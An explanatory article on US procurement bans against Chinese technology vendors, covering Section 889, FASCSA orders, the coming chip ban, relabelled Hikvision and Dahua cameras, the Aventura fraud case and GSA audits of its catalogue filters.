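# Why Bans on Technology Vendors Leak Through Procurement and White-Labelling, and What That Means for AI

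## What does a ban on a technology vendor forbid?

A vendor ban forbids buying, using, selling or importing products because of which company made them. An inspector can test whether a camera meets a safety standard, but whether a vendor ban covers it depends on who manufactured or designed it, which may not be apparent from the outside.

The main American example is Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence-policy law, which Congress passed in August 2018. Representative Vicky Hartzler of Missouri proposed it as an amendment. According to the *NDAA Video Surveillance Ban / Blacklists Guide* (2020) from IPVM, a video-surveillance trade publication, she argued that Chinese-made cameras exposed the government to serious vulnerabilities, and had earlier objected to Hikvision cameras at an Army base in her district. Researchers had also found severe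 security holes in Hikvision and Dahua products, and a recent Chinese law required companies to help the country's intelligence agencies.

### The five companies and the two halves of Section 889

Section 889 names five Chinese companies. It covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also covers video-surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, which makes radios, and from the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, if that equipment is meant for public safety, the security of government buildings, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or "other national security purposes". Services that these companies provide, or that run on their equipment, count too. The Secretary of Defense may add the products of any firm that the Secretary reasonably believes the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to. Anything that meets this definition is covered,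 whatever brand it carries.

The law has two main provisions, which lawyers call Part A and Part B. Part A, in force since 13 August 2019, prohibits federal agencies from obtaining covered equipment, or any system that depends on it, and from extending or renewing a contract to do so. It applies to every executive agency, from the FBI to the National Park Service. IPVM notes that it also covers off-the-shelf goods and micro-purchases, the small buys that agencies make with little paperwork.

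Part B, in force since 13 August 2020, goes much further. It bars agencies from contracting with a firm that itself uses covered equipment, even if that use has nothing to do with government work. IPVM gives the example of a Japanese builder that can no longer win State Department contracts because it watches its Tokyo office through Hikvision cameras. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's common purchasing, was equally strict about Ethiopia, where a contractor who knows that the state's monopoly internet provider runs on covered equipment must declare itself a user of such equipment.

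A third provision took effect on the same day as Part B. It bars recipients of federal grants and loans, including local schools and synagogues, from spending that money on covered equipment. It does not govern what they buy with their own funds.

### The phrases on which coverage turns

The ban covers equipment "produced by" a listed company. Many camera brands do not make cameras. They buy them from an original equipment manufacturer (OEM) and sell them under their own brand, an ordinary and often lawful practice called white-labelling. A Hikvision camera sold under another brand is still covered, because Hikvision produced it. It is harder to tell whether the ban covers a product that an unlisted factory builds to a listed company's design, and for years the rules left "produced" undefined.

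In June 2026 the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR, the rulebook for federal purchasing), proposed in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) that "produced" would mean "manufactured, designed, developed, or licensed intellectual property". That would cover equipment from the unlisted factory. However, this explanation appears only in the line on Huawei and ZTE, while the line on Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua repeats "produced" without it. The Council probably intends one meaning throughout, since its summary presents the change as a clarification of the whole definition, but the omission matters because white-labelling matters most for the camera makers.

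The ban also covers any "subsidiary or affiliate" of the five companies. The current rules, *FAR Overhaul*, Part 40, define a subsidiary as a company in which a parent owns more than 50 percent, directly or through another subsidiary. They don't define an affiliate, which ordinarily means a company tied to another by ownership or control. Part 40 is much more specific about Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company that Congress banned a year earlier, and explicitly covers successor companies, changes of name, and firms under common control. Officials list the "known" subsidiaries and affiliates of the five companies in the System for Award Management (SAM), the government's contractor database, so a new company with an unfamiliar name stays off the list until somebody traces its owners. A brand that only buys cameras from Hikvision is usually neither a subsidiary nor an affiliate, so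 the ban covers its Hikvision-made models but not the rest of its range.

The ban also applies to covered equipment inside another product if it is a "substantial or essential component", meaning one "necessary for the proper function or performance" of the equipment, system or service. IPVM, a trade publication, concludes that every camera with a HiSilicon processor is covered, because HiSilicon belongs to Huawei and a camera cannot work without its processor. That reading depends on treating a camera chip as Huawei telecommunications equipment. The 2026 proposal would make it easier to defend, because it defines telecommunications equipment broadly enough to include anything used to produce or transmit images. The proposal would also exclude components that serve only an ancillary function.

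A component that fails this test can still count as "critical technology", a term that now refers mainly to items on export-control lists. The proposal would replace the lists with a test of whether the system can operate adequately without the technology. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026) calls this significantly different from the current definition.

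### What Section 889 leaves alone

Part A covers new purchases and renewals. It does not require an agency to remove a camera it bought in 2017, but the agency may not renew a contract for the system. Part B is stricter about old equipment that a contractor owns, because it applies to current use, regardless of when the equipment was bought. An agency may therefore lawfully keep a camera that would disqualify one of its suppliers from the contract.

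The law also exempts services that connect to somebody else's network, such as roaming and backhaul (the links between local cell towers and the core network). It exempts equipment that cannot route user data or make it visible, such as copper cabling. Chinese manufacturers outside the five are free to sell unless the Defense Department adds them. Private businesses with no federal contracts or grants may still buy the banned equipment. Part B binds only the prime contractor, the firm that signs with the government, so a subcontractor may keep using Dahua cameras in its own warehouse.

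Part B took effect without defining "use", so distributors were unsure whether selling boxed cameras to shops counted. IPVM warned in 2020 that an installer who still maintained an old Hikvision system at a pizza parlour would lose federal work, because maintenance counted as a covered service. The 2026 proposal would reverse that result. Commercial sales, maintenance, testing, warranty work and employees' personal devices would not individually count as use.

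Waivers were narrow. The head of an agency could grant a one-time waiver to an applicant with a compelling reason, a full account of the covered equipment and a plan to phase it out. These waivers had to end by August 2021 for Part A and August 2022 for Part B, and GSA described them as "really delayed implementation". The Director of National Intelligence can still waive either part, with no end date, for national security reasons. In 2020 the Defense Department used such a waiver to keep buying food, clothing and other low-risk goods for a few weeks from firms that used covered equipment. The grant provision has no waiver.

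### Four kinds of restriction

Section 889 is a procurement ban. Three other kinds of restriction are also often called bans, and they bind different people.

| Restriction | What it stops | Who must obey | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Public bodies buying the product | Agencies and the firms that sell to them | Section 889 |
| Removal order | Continued use of installed equipment | Whoever holds the equipment | Orders under the 2018 supply-chain act |
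| Bar on sale or import | The product reaching the home market | Makers, importers and sellers | Treasury sanctions on imports from North Korea |
| Export control | The product reaching a forbidden buyer or country | Exporters, and often later resellers | The Commerce Control List |

These differences explain much of what happens after a ban. Under a procurement ban alone, American shops can lawfully sell a camera that no federal agency may buy. The product therefore stays in American warehouses and catalogues that also serve public buyers. A bar on sale or import cuts off that supply, which is how the equipment-authorisation rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) work for new models. With an export control, such as the one on advanced AI chips, the seller is known and the doubt is instead about the buyer.

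Bans that require removing installed equipment are slow and expensive to carry out. Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC reimburses telecoms carriers for removing and replacing risky equipment. Carriers that take the money have a fixed term to finish the work, but the FCC was still granting extensions in 2026.

Congress has also passed other procurement bans, which differ in scope. The Defense Department has its own ban on Huawei and ZTE, from the fiscal 2018 act, alongside Section 889. Another ban, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), stops the department from contracting with companies on its list of "Chinese military companies" from 30 June 2026, and from buying goods that contain those companies' products from 30 June 2027. A third covers components as soon as it takes effect on 23 December 2027, when agencies may no longer buy electronics that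 include chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, with limited exceptions (Inside Government Contracts, *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition*, 2026).

### Orders under the 2018 supply-chain act

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets officials name companies by order, which is faster than naming them in a statute. A FASCSA order can exclude a company or a product from federal purchasing. It can also require agencies to remove a product from their information systems, which Section 889 does not require. Orders can cover software and "cloud computing services of all types" as well as hardware, so an official could name an AI service.

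Three officials may issue these orders, each for a different part of the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security's orders apply to civilian agencies. The Secretary of Defense's orders apply to the Defense Department and to national security systems, meaning those used for intelligence, military command or weapons, even where another agency runs them. The Director of National Intelligence's orders apply to the intelligence agencies and to any system that handles sensitive compartmented information, which is classified material from intelligence sources and methods. A product banned in one department can therefore be legal in another.

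An order does not automatically apply to every contract. Bidders must search SAM for the phrase "FASCSA order", and contractors must repeat the search at least every three months. If an order appears after an agency has invited bids, it binds the bidders only once the agency amends the invitation. For a contract already running, the agency must add the order within six months of deciding that it should apply, or record in the file why it missed the deadline. Agencies may also ask the issuing official for an exemption.

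The same act lets a single agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* notes that contractors may therefore have to watch for agency-level exclusions as well as the broader orders. The FAR Council's 2026 proposal would write this power into the regulation, though not for micro-purchases.

### Where the rules are now

Until 2025, the Section 889 rules were in FAR subpart 4.21 and the FASCSA rules were in subpart 4.23. An executive order in April 2025 led to a rewrite of the whole FAR. Both sets of rules moved to Part 40, which the FAR Council had created as a bare framework in 2024. They now share one list with the bans on Kaspersky, TikTok and certain foreign drones.

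The Department of Homeland Security adopted the new text from 3 November 2025 through a memorandum, *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-23) for FAR Part 40*. The seller's declaration is now in provision 52.240-90, and the prohibitions are in clause 52.240-91. The DoD followed on 1 February 2026. Formally these are deviations: agencies apply the new text in place of the codified regulation while the Council works through ordinary rulemaking. The Council's proposal of 23 June 2026 would make Part 40 permanent, with new clause numbers and the changed definitions above. Comments closed in July, and in October FedScoop's *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026) was still urging companies to help shape the wider overhaul.

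### From the factory to the government office

A reseller sells products it did not make, often to the government under a standing contract. Self-certification is a seller's own declaration that its products comply, with no outside check. Under the current text, a company makes that declaration by submitting an offer, after a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already has. The inquiry need not include an audit. Only a seller who cannot declare compliance has to file a detailed disclosure, which names the manufacturer and states whether it was the original equipment manufacturer (OEM) or a distributor.

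The diagram follows one camera along this route. Each "GAP" marks a point where the people handling the camera can lose track of who made it, or where Section 889 stops applying.

```
COMPONENT MAKER supplies the processor
   |  GAP: the chip maker's name stays inside the case
   v
FACTORY (the OEM) builds the camera
   |  GAP: the owner may be an affiliate nobody has listed
   v
BRAND OWNER adds its own label and model number
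   |  GAP: the OEM's name can vanish from box and invoice
   v
RESELLER puts the camera in its catalogue
   |  GAP: the reseller may know only what the brand told it
   |  GAP: a city spending its own money can buy here, lawfully
   v
CONTRACTOR offers the camera and self-certifies
   |  GAP: the inquiry stops at information already in hand
   v
CONTRACTING OFFICER reviews the offer if needed
   |  GAP: SAM lists the banned firm; the offer may not name it
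   v
GOVERNMENT OFFICE mounts the camera on the wall
      GAP: Section 889 orders no search and no removal
```

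## How does banned equipment end up under another company's name?

Banned equipment usually ends up under another company's name because that company white-labels it and doesn't say who built it. Much more rarely, a seller lies about where its products come from and works with the factory to remove the evidence. Either way, a government office can end up with a Hikvision or Dahua camera under another name, but only the lie is a crime in itself.

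### What a relabeller changes

The brand owner needs no factory or engineers. It chooses a model from the manufacturer's range, supplies a logo and colour scheme, gives the camera its own model number and writes a data sheet. According to IPVM's *SIA Plays Dumb On OEMs And Hikua Ban* ("Hikua" is its joint name for Hikvision and Dahua), the usual practice is to reskin the product, leaving the hardware and the firmware (the software built into the device) essentially the same. IPVM compared LTS, a brand that sells Hikvision cameras, to a person who claims to have built a computer after picking the options on Dell's website. As evidence, it cited its own tests comparing Hikvision cameras with those of LTS and Interlogix, a brand that belonged to the American conglomerate United Technologies (UTC).

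| Part of the camera | What the brand owner changes | What stays as the factory made it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Logo, colour, sometimes the casing | Usually the shape |
| Model number and paperwork | Everything | Nothing that a buyer would see |
| Circuit board | Nothing | Chips, layout, any printed initials |
| Firmware | Logo and colours on the screens | The code, including its security flaws |
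| Network behaviour | Nothing | How the camera exchanges data with recorders and software |

A purchasing officer mostly sees the first two rows. The security worries that led to the ban are about the last three.

In September 2019, five weeks after Part A took effect, Fort Gordon, home of the Army's Cyber Center of Excellence, invited bids for 54 Honeywell cameras. IPVM's *US Army Base To Buy Banned Honeywell Surveillance* (2019) explained that the model, part of Honeywell's Performance Series, was a relabelled Dahua product. Honeywell's website marked some cameras as compliant, such as the 30 Series made by the Taiwanese company Vivotek, but did not mark those that failed to comply. IPVM had raised this with Honeywell's managers a month earlier, yet the Performance Series page still gave no warning. A buyer at Fort Gordon could therefore tell a banned Honeywell camera from a lawful one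 only by noticing that the compliance label was missing.

The same cameras also carried over Dahua's firmware. That month Honeywell disclosed that the model had a flaw from Dahua that could let an outsider eavesdrop through it, but only after IPVM had called attention to the problem. A customer who followed Dahua's security notices would have had no reason to think they applied to a Honeywell camera.

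The episode shows that a specialist cyber-security base could ask for banned equipment by name without realising it. It does not prove that the base ever installed the cameras, because an invitation to bid is not a purchase and IPVM expected the Army to cancel the order. IPVM said that dozens of American companies, including Honeywell, UTC and Stanley, sold relabelled Dahua or Hikvision products, and it keeps public directories of such brands.

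IPVM calls these companies "pretend manufacturers" and accuses them of deceiving their customers. "Deceiving" is a harsh word for not saying who made the equipment, which many buyers would regard as normal commercial practice. But because the maker isn't disclosed, a reseller that offers the camera to an agency and declares that it complies with Section 889 may not know that the declaration is false.

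### Is a relabelled camera still "produced by" the banned company?

The Security Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body for companies that make and sell security equipment, wrote in a published update on the ban that the statute "does not address the extent to which, if any, the prohibition could apply" to equipment that American or other manufacturers produce using "elements" from a banned company. IPVM took this to mean that a Hikvision camera with an American label would count as an American product. It asked SIA about this directly and had no answer after five exchanges. IPVM also noted that many of SIA's members make money from relabelling.

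SIA claimed only that the statute left a gap, which was more careful than IPVM's version of its sentence. For an ordinary relabelled camera, though, there isn't much of a gap. Congress banned equipment that the listed companies "produced", which is different from equipment they sell or put their name on, and choosing a camera's colours wouldn't normally count as producing it. Even if a new label did make the American company the producer, Part A also covers any equipment that uses covered equipment as a substantial or essential component, and a relabelled Hikvision camera is a Hikvision camera with a different badge.

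SIA's doubt is more reasonable when the American company does much of the development itself. For example, a firm might design its own video recorder, write the software and buy one circuit board from Dahua. That firm does produce the recorder, so whether the ban applies depends on whether the recorder can work properly without the Dahua board, and reasonable people could disagree about that for some products. The FAR Council's proposed definition of "produced" would leave less room for disagreement, but only if it extends to the camera makers. Until then, a seller who wants to believe that its product falls outside the ban can find some support in the text.

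### Aventura: a false American manufacturer

From 2006 until federal agents arrested its executives in November 2019, Aventura Technologies, a security-equipment company in Commack, on Long Island, imported cameras and other equipment, mostly from China, and sold it all as American-made. Its sales totaled more than $112 million between 2008 and 2019, including over $20 million in federal contracts, according to the IRS's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation* (2024). The equipment went to Army and Air Force bases, Energy Department facilities, Navy installations and aircraft carriers, prosecutors told Newsday (*Aventura Technologies, of Commack, pleads guilty to selling Chinese goods*).

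Most of this happened before Section 889 took effect, and prosecutors did not charge the company under it. They used older fraud laws and the customs rule that imported goods must be marked with their country of origin. The case matters here because investigators seized the company's emails, which describe in detail how a seller and a factory hide the factory's identity.

Aventura covered its products and trade-show stands with American flags, and its sales staff claimed that it was the only American manufacturer of security equipment. The price list it filed with GSA did not describe any item as Chinese. Visitors to the headquarters saw a fake laboratory, with white coats left on the chairs for nonexistent staff. Employees also pointed out a building where they said classified government work took place, but Aventura neither owned nor occupied it. When a potential distributor in Qatar asked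 in 2018 for proof that the cameras were American, company head Jack Cabasso sent a photograph of workers on an assembly line, taken from a trade magazine's article about a factory in Hangzhou.

In November 2016, Cabasso emailed GSA to accuse 12 other contractors of selling cameras from a Chinese manufacturer that he called "actually the Communist Chinese Government". Aventura had wired money to the same manufacturer three weeks earlier, and wired more six days later. A shipment of about 1,800 pounds followed in December. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but it was a state-linked camera maker with a factory in Hangzhou, which fits Hikvision. Cabasso's complaint may well have been accurate, and it drew attention to a trade he was in himself.

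### What the factories did for Aventura

Some cameras left the factory in China already carrying Aventura's logo, an American flag and the words "Made in USA". Staff used the verb "Aventurize" for preparing a product this way, a prosecutor told the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Transcript of Change of Plea Hearing* (2024). At the warehouse in Commack, workers replaced the Chinese shipping labels on the boxes with new ones addressed to American customers.

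Equipment with new logos and boxes can still be traced through its housing and circuit boards. The Department of Justice's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. and its Senior Management Charged with Fraud, Money Laundering* (2019) quotes a November 2018 email from Cabasso to one manufacturer about making sure that customers "cannot trace" the products to it. He conceded that the housings were a problem, because the manufacturer showed the same ones on its own website, but wrote that the biggest problem was the manufacturer's initials on the circuit boards. He had already "lost several potential customers" because another supplier marked its boards in the same way. The manufacturer agreed to leave its initials off everything it shipped to Aventura.

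Hiding the manufacturer's name was harder in software. A month later, an Aventura employee complained to a different manufacturer that its name appeared in plain text in the data passing between the server and the user's computer. The manufacturer replied that it could not change this. Cabasso answered that "WE CANNOT HAVE CUSTOMERS ABLE TO SEE" the name, and added that a customer who received a sample had found the manufacturer's branding in the operating system.

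An ordinary relabeller leaves these same traces in place because it has no reason to remove them. Aventura wanted to remove them and had suppliers willing to help, but it still could not remove them all. Some private buyers evidently opened the product, saw the initials and went elsewhere, while federal agencies kept ordering from the price list.

### How investigators caught Aventura

Accounts differ on how the Aventura investigation began. The South China Morning Post's *Aventura Technologies, which supplies US military, charged with selling illegal Chinese surveillance*, which carried a Reuters report, traced the discovery to a Chinese security-service badge in a device's software. Newsday, citing officials, reported that the case began a year earlier, in 2017, with a call to the hotline of GSA's inspector general. Both can be true, since a tip may open a case that needs physical evidence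 to proceed.

That evidence came from 25 body cameras that Aventura sold to the Air Force in 2018, under a contract that did not allow Chinese goods. In August a service member noticed Chinese characters on one camera's screen. A specialist downloaded the camera's firmware and found the logos of the US Air Force, China's Ministry of Public Security and a Chinese manufacturer. Someone had saved all three with the same software, on a computer set to a Chinese time zone. Prosecutors concluded that the manufacturer knew the Air Force was a likely user, and it is hard to see why else a factory would load an Air Force logo.

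Investigators still had to connect individual shipments from China to government orders, so customs officers began intercepting Aventura's imports and marking them in invisible ink. In March 2019 the Navy ordered a $13,500 night-vision camera that the GSA price list described as American. The next month, officers at a shipping facility in Queens found a matching camera in a consignment from China and marked it. Two weeks later it arrived at the submarine base in Groton, Connecticut.

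The Energy Department had ordered about $156,000 worth of automated turnstiles for a site in Tennessee. Customs officers marked matching turnstiles in January 2019, and these reached Tennessee a month later in what looked like the same crates, with scraps of paper and glue where the Chinese shipping labels had been. An agent from the department's inspector general then called Christine Lazarus, an Aventura executive, who said the turnstiles were made in New York. This evidence proved that the turnstiles came from China and that Lazarus had lied about it, but dealing with one mid-sized supplier took customs officers, undercover calls and the co-operation of several inspectors general.

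### Pleas and sentences

All seven people charged pleaded guilty, and the company followed on 19 March 2024. Aventura also admitted to a second fraud, in which it won government contracts reserved for businesses run by women by presenting Cabasso's wife, Frances, as chief executive when she worked as a bookkeeper elsewhere. The company agreed to dissolve, serve three years' probation while dissolving, pay restitution set by the judge, and forfeit more than $3 million in assets and over 7,000 items of merchandise. The forfeited property included its headquarters and its interest in a 70-foot yacht.

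Frances Cabasso received two years' supervised release on 29 October 2024, against a guideline range of 10 to 16 months in prison. Jack Cabasso's guideline range was 121 to 151 months. He and the company were due to be sentenced on 21 January 2025, according to the Department of Justice's victim notice, *United States v. Jack Cabasso*, which records no sentence for either. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that Jack Cabasso had earlier fraud and grand-larceny convictions going back to the 1980s and had received 21 months in 1992 for juror tampering.

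His lawyer called the case "selective prosecution", arguing that iPhones and many other everyday electronics also come from China. But unlike Apple, Aventura told the Navy that it built its products on Long Island. The prosecution had little to do with Chinese manufacture as such. If Aventura had sold the same cameras openly to private customers, with the correct country of origin, the charges about origin would have had no basis.

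### The leaked assessment of Hikvision

How much white-labelled equipment still reaches federal agencies is harder to establish, because most of the evidence is secret. The BBC's *Hikvision* describes a US government document that leaked in 2023. According to the document, white-labelled Hikvision products were still available to US government customers in January of that year, more than three years after Part A took effect. Its analysts thought the products would probably remain in government supply chains, because Hikvision was masking its exports to keep its access to American and allied markets. They accused the company of "using relationships with resellers to disguise its products for sale to government suppliers" and of working with Chinese intelligence, and thought this gave Beijing ways into the Defense Department's networks.

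Hikvision denied breaking the law. A spokesperson told the BBC that the company had clear, longstanding policies against the improper labelling of its products, and had worked with the US government for years to keep them out of the government's supply chain. The spokesperson did not answer when the BBC asked whether Hikvision works with Chinese intelligence agencies. The company has said in the past that it cannot access its customers' data and so cannot share it.

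The claim about availability is plausible, since Fort Gordon had already shown how easily a relabelled camera could turn up in an order. The BBC's account gives too little support for the claim about intent. It includes no brands, quantities or contracts, and ordinary white-labelling would produce the same result without a plan. Aventura's emails do prove that some Chinese factories will remove their names on request, but the manufacturers in them remain unnamed.

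Hikvision's denial also does not cover lawful relabelling. Under a policy against "improper" labelling, the company could still sell cameras to a brand that lawfully puts its own name on them, and that brand's resellers may then sell them to an agency.

### Banned chips inside other companies' devices

A banned component is harder to find than a relabelled camera. The camera has one maker, whom a determined buyer can identify, but buyers rarely ask who made the parts inside a product. Something close to white-labelling is also normal in the chip industry. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy chips made by three Chinese companies, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. SMIC is a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and those chips usually carry the designer's name. CXMT and YMTC make memory chips, which other firms can build into memory modules and storage drives and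 sell under their own brands.

Honeywell almost certainly knew it was buying cameras from Dahua, but a printer company that buys a circuit board may not know who made a small chip on it, because the board's supplier bought the chip from a distributor. When the FAR Council asked for advice on the ban in 2024, some of the 18 respondents warned that banned parts can enter a product at almost every stage of manufacturing.

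The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) would put into effect the chip ban in Section 5949 of the fiscal 2023 defence act. In one respect, the rule reaches further into a product than Section 889 does. Agencies could not buy an electronic product that includes a banned chip. For critical systems, they also could not buy an electronic product that uses another product containing one. In the Council's example, an agency could not buy a drone's ground control station for a critical system if the drone had a banned chip, even if the station had none. Micro-purchases would not be exempt.

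The chip ban is narrower in another respect. Part B of Section 889 covers the electronics in contractors' own offices, and when Congress passed the chip ban, contractors did not know whether it would too. The National Law Review said the proposed rule had helped to settle the question. Under the proposal, contractors would certify what they provide to the government, but not the equipment they use themselves, such as their accountants' laptops.

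Under the proposed chip rule, sellers would still certify their own compliance, but they would have to investigate first. Section 889 lets a seller rely on information it already has. The chip rule would require the seller to trace the chips in its products by searching suppliers' and manufacturers' websites or using supply-chain tracing tools. If that failed, it would have to ask its suppliers to make inquiries and certify in turn. A contractor that later found or suspected a banned chip in something it had delivered would have 72 hours to report it, although the statute allows up to 60 days.

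Under the proposal, a contractor who reports a banned chip in a product that another company made would face no civil liability for it. A contractor who made the product would get the same protection only after a thorough, documented effort to find and remove the chips. This seems sensible, since suppliers are the most likely to discover a hidden component and have good reason to keep quiet about it.

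Some banned chips would legally remain in government equipment. Agencies would not have to remove equipment they acquired before the deadline, and could keep buying spare parts containing banned chips for the life of that equipment. Commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt until 23 December 2028.

The Commerce Department is also considering a public list of companies that have certified their products as free of banned chips. Contractors could rely on the list unless they had reason to doubt an entry. That would save thousands of firms from asking the same questions, but if a supplier near the start of the chain wrongly certified a part, the error would go unchecked in every product containing that part.

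The Council published the proposed rule on 17 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April, but does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The deadline applies even without a final rule, because Congress wrote the date into the statute. JD Supra's *Proposed FAR Rule on Semiconductors* advised contractors to start reviewing their chip supplies without waiting. The law firm Wiley warned in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* that companies may need to redesign products to replace the banned chips.

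## Why do sellers' declarations and catalogue filters miss it?

GSA has two main checks to keep banned equipment out of its catalogue, and both depend on what the seller writes. The seller declares that it provides nothing banned, and software searches the seller's catalogue entries for the names of banned companies. A relabelled camera can pass both checks without anybody lying, because the reseller often knows, and enters, only the brand on the box.

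### Buying from a standing contract

A federal office that needs a camera can order one through the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts in which GSA has already agreed prices, delivery terms and warranties. The GSA Office of Inspector General (2023), the agency's internal watchdog, describes the Schedule as a $40 billion programme. It offers nearly 64 million products and services.

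Each seller publishes a price list. To add a product, the seller submits a contract modification for a GSA contracting officer to approve. The new list then goes into GSA Advantage, an online shop for government buyers. The contracting officer should check at that point that the list contains nothing banned. But a senior GSA compliance official told auditors that the seller alone was responsible for compliance.

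The GSA Office of Inspector General's *IT Reseller Contracts Present Significant Challenges for GSA’s Schedules Program* (2016) estimated that resellers held 86 percent of the contracts behind IT sales on GSA Advantage and made 95 percent of those sales. The 75 bestselling items had an average of 15 resellers each, and one had 128. Each reseller makes its own declaration and writes its own catalogue entry, so GSA cannot settle a product's status once.

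### What the declarations missed

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items* (2023) reports that GSA's own filter found banned items on 23 contracts between November 2018 and February 2022. All 23 sellers had certified in SAM that they neither provided nor used such equipment.

The declarations gave officials no warning in any of the 23 cases. This doesn't tell us how many declarations are false overall, because the auditors looked up only those of sellers GSA had already caught. A few of the declarations they looked up may have been true, because some of the banned items were antivirus software covered by the earlier ban on Kaspersky, for which sellers had a separate duty to report.

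### What the filter caught

About once a quarter, GSA's filter, the Prohibited Products Robomod, searches GSA Advantage for keywords, including the names of the banned companies, and specialists review the items it flags. If they judge an item banned, GSA hides it from buyers and issues a modification to remove it from the seller's contract.

In nine rounds the filter flagged 2,787 items, and the specialists found that 32 of them, or 1.1 percent, were banned. Some of the others were flagged correctly, because the filter also looks for accessories that work only with banned equipment. The law permits these accessories, but GSA removes them anyway. The auditors did not count them separately.

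The filter also misses suspect items. Its low hit rate would otherwise be tolerable, since about 310 items a round is a manageable amount of checking. When the auditors searched GSA Advantage themselves, they found 12 more suspect items. Two had a banned company's name in the description: a Dahua video decoder and an adapter listed under ZTE. The other ten were items that GSA had already hidden and that sellers had put back under slightly different part numbers. For example, a wireless gateway numbered USG40W came back as USG40WNB.

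GSA recognised known items by a catalogue number that it assigned to each listing. If a seller changed the part number, the manufacturer's name or the unit of sale, the system assigned a new number, and the item was no longer on GSA's list of items to hide. A GSA official said it was unclear whether sellers had made the changes on purpose. The same official later told the auditors that only one of the two named items was banned, and that only two of the ten relisted ones still contained banned software. By GSA's count, the filter had missed three banned items rather than 12, but a few extra characters had still been enough to get a known product past it.

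### Why a search for names cannot find a renamed product

Before the ban took effect, a search for Hikvision or Dahua on GSA Advantage found their products. IPVM's *Dahua and Hikvision Products Illegally Sold To US Government GSA* counted about 3,500 listings, some of which gave the country of origin as the United States, Switzerland, Mexico or Taiwan. Both manufacturers said they had not sold to GSA and were sending cease-and-desist letters to the sellers. By the time of the audit, a search for the banned names found only two items that the filter had missed, so GSA seems to have removed most of the openly labelled goods.

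A relabelled camera's catalogue entry does not include the banned manufacturer's name. A Honeywell camera built by Dahua is listed as a Honeywell camera, so GSA cannot find it by searching for "Dahua". The auditors used the same keywords as GSA, so their search would have missed these cameras too. The count of 32 banned items is therefore a minimum, and the true number is probably much higher.

GSA could add the relabellers' names to its keywords, but a search for "Honeywell" would also flag the company's lawful cameras. To avoid that, the list would have to name individual models, and somebody would have to establish who made each one. The search would also need reliable model numbers, which the catalogue doesn't have.

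The GSA Office of Inspector General's *The Processes FAS Uses to Ensure It Awards and Collects Accurate Product* (2026) is about the Federal Acquisition Service (FAS), GSA's purchasing arm. Auditors found 12 versions of HP's name in the manufacturer field, including "HPI" and "N/A". Some entries for Samsung products listed Targus as the manufacturer, and a Gerber multi-tool had six part numbers in the catalogue.

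Sellers often alter part numbers for legitimate reasons. GSA Advantage does not let a seller list the same manufacturer and part number twice on one contract, so sellers add characters to distinguish pack sizes. GSA also lets them alter numbers to show different options. An altered part number is therefore poor evidence of evasion, and a filter that flagged every one would catch many ordinary products.

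The audit was about overpaying, and it tested GSA's pricing software, which matches identical products by name and part number. The software found prices from all its sources for only 12 of 52 sampled part numbers. GSA's acting commissioner for purchasing replied that varying part numbers were not necessarily inaccurate, that GSA had other ways of grouping similar items, and that the 2024 data no longer reflected its systems. The auditors then ran the same sample through the replacement software. It found prices from all sources for 11 part numbers and no price for 18, up from nine. If GSA's software often fails to match two listings of the same Samsung monitor, it is unlikely to connect an Amcrest recorder with the Dahua model it came from.

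### Hidden in the shop, still on the price list

Hiding an item on GSA Advantage does not remove it from the seller's price list, and agencies can order from that list by other routes, which is where most of the money goes. In the year to July 2015, agencies bought $84.1 million of IT through GSA Advantage, while sales on the IT schedule, including services, came to $14.8 billion for fiscal 2015.

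The 2023 auditors checked the price lists of 34 contracts and found banned items on four, or 12 percent. They chose contracts where they expected trouble: the 23 that GSA had already caught, and 11 others with some link to a banned company. The 12 percent is therefore not an estimate for the whole schedule. It is better evidence of how poorly GSA followed up on problems it already knew about.

| Items on the reseller's price list | When GSA issued removal modifications | What happened |
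|---|---|---|
| A software licence from a banned company | December 2020, January 2022 | Still listed in July 2022 |
| 21 kinds of banned antivirus software | December 2020, April 2021, September 2021 | Listed until March 2023 |
| Nine kinds of banned antivirus software | None reported | Removed after the auditors raised it |
| Three modems | September 2022 | No new price list by late March 2023, when GSA cancelled the contract |

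GSA had no process for checking that sellers carried out these modifications, and it could be slow to issue them. In one case it hid an item on 4 February 2022 but did not tell the seller to remove it until 19 May. Another seller had 30 days to remove an item but took 140 days.

A GSA analyst assessed sellers who kept offering banned or closely related items, a step GSA officials described as educational. Of 26 sellers assessed, four still had banned items on their price lists afterwards. One of the four never answered, and the analyst stopped trying to reach it. Guidance from January 2022 suggested a letter of concern for each offence and, only at the fourth, a warning that GSA would not extend the contract. It set no deadlines for these steps.

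GSA knew of over 400 subsidiaries and affiliates of the banned companies but did not look for their products until February 2022, more than two years after the ban took effect. One subsidiary made about $87,000 in schedule sales in fiscal 2020 and kept its contract until March 2022. GSA also did not track which agencies had bought banned items, so it could not warn them. Michelle Westrup, one of the audit's managers, told Federal News Network that GSA knew of a few such purchases and that most of the sellers at fault were resellers.

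### Resellers who knew only the brand

In 2021 The Intercept and IPVM matched purchase records with the equipment and found relabelled cameras and recorders in several military orders. In September 2020 the Army bought an Amcrest video recorder from a reseller, Global Data Center, to store footage of fish at a project near Walla Walla, Washington. IPVM concluded that it was a Dahua model with a different front panel. The rear ports were identical and the software was nearly identical.

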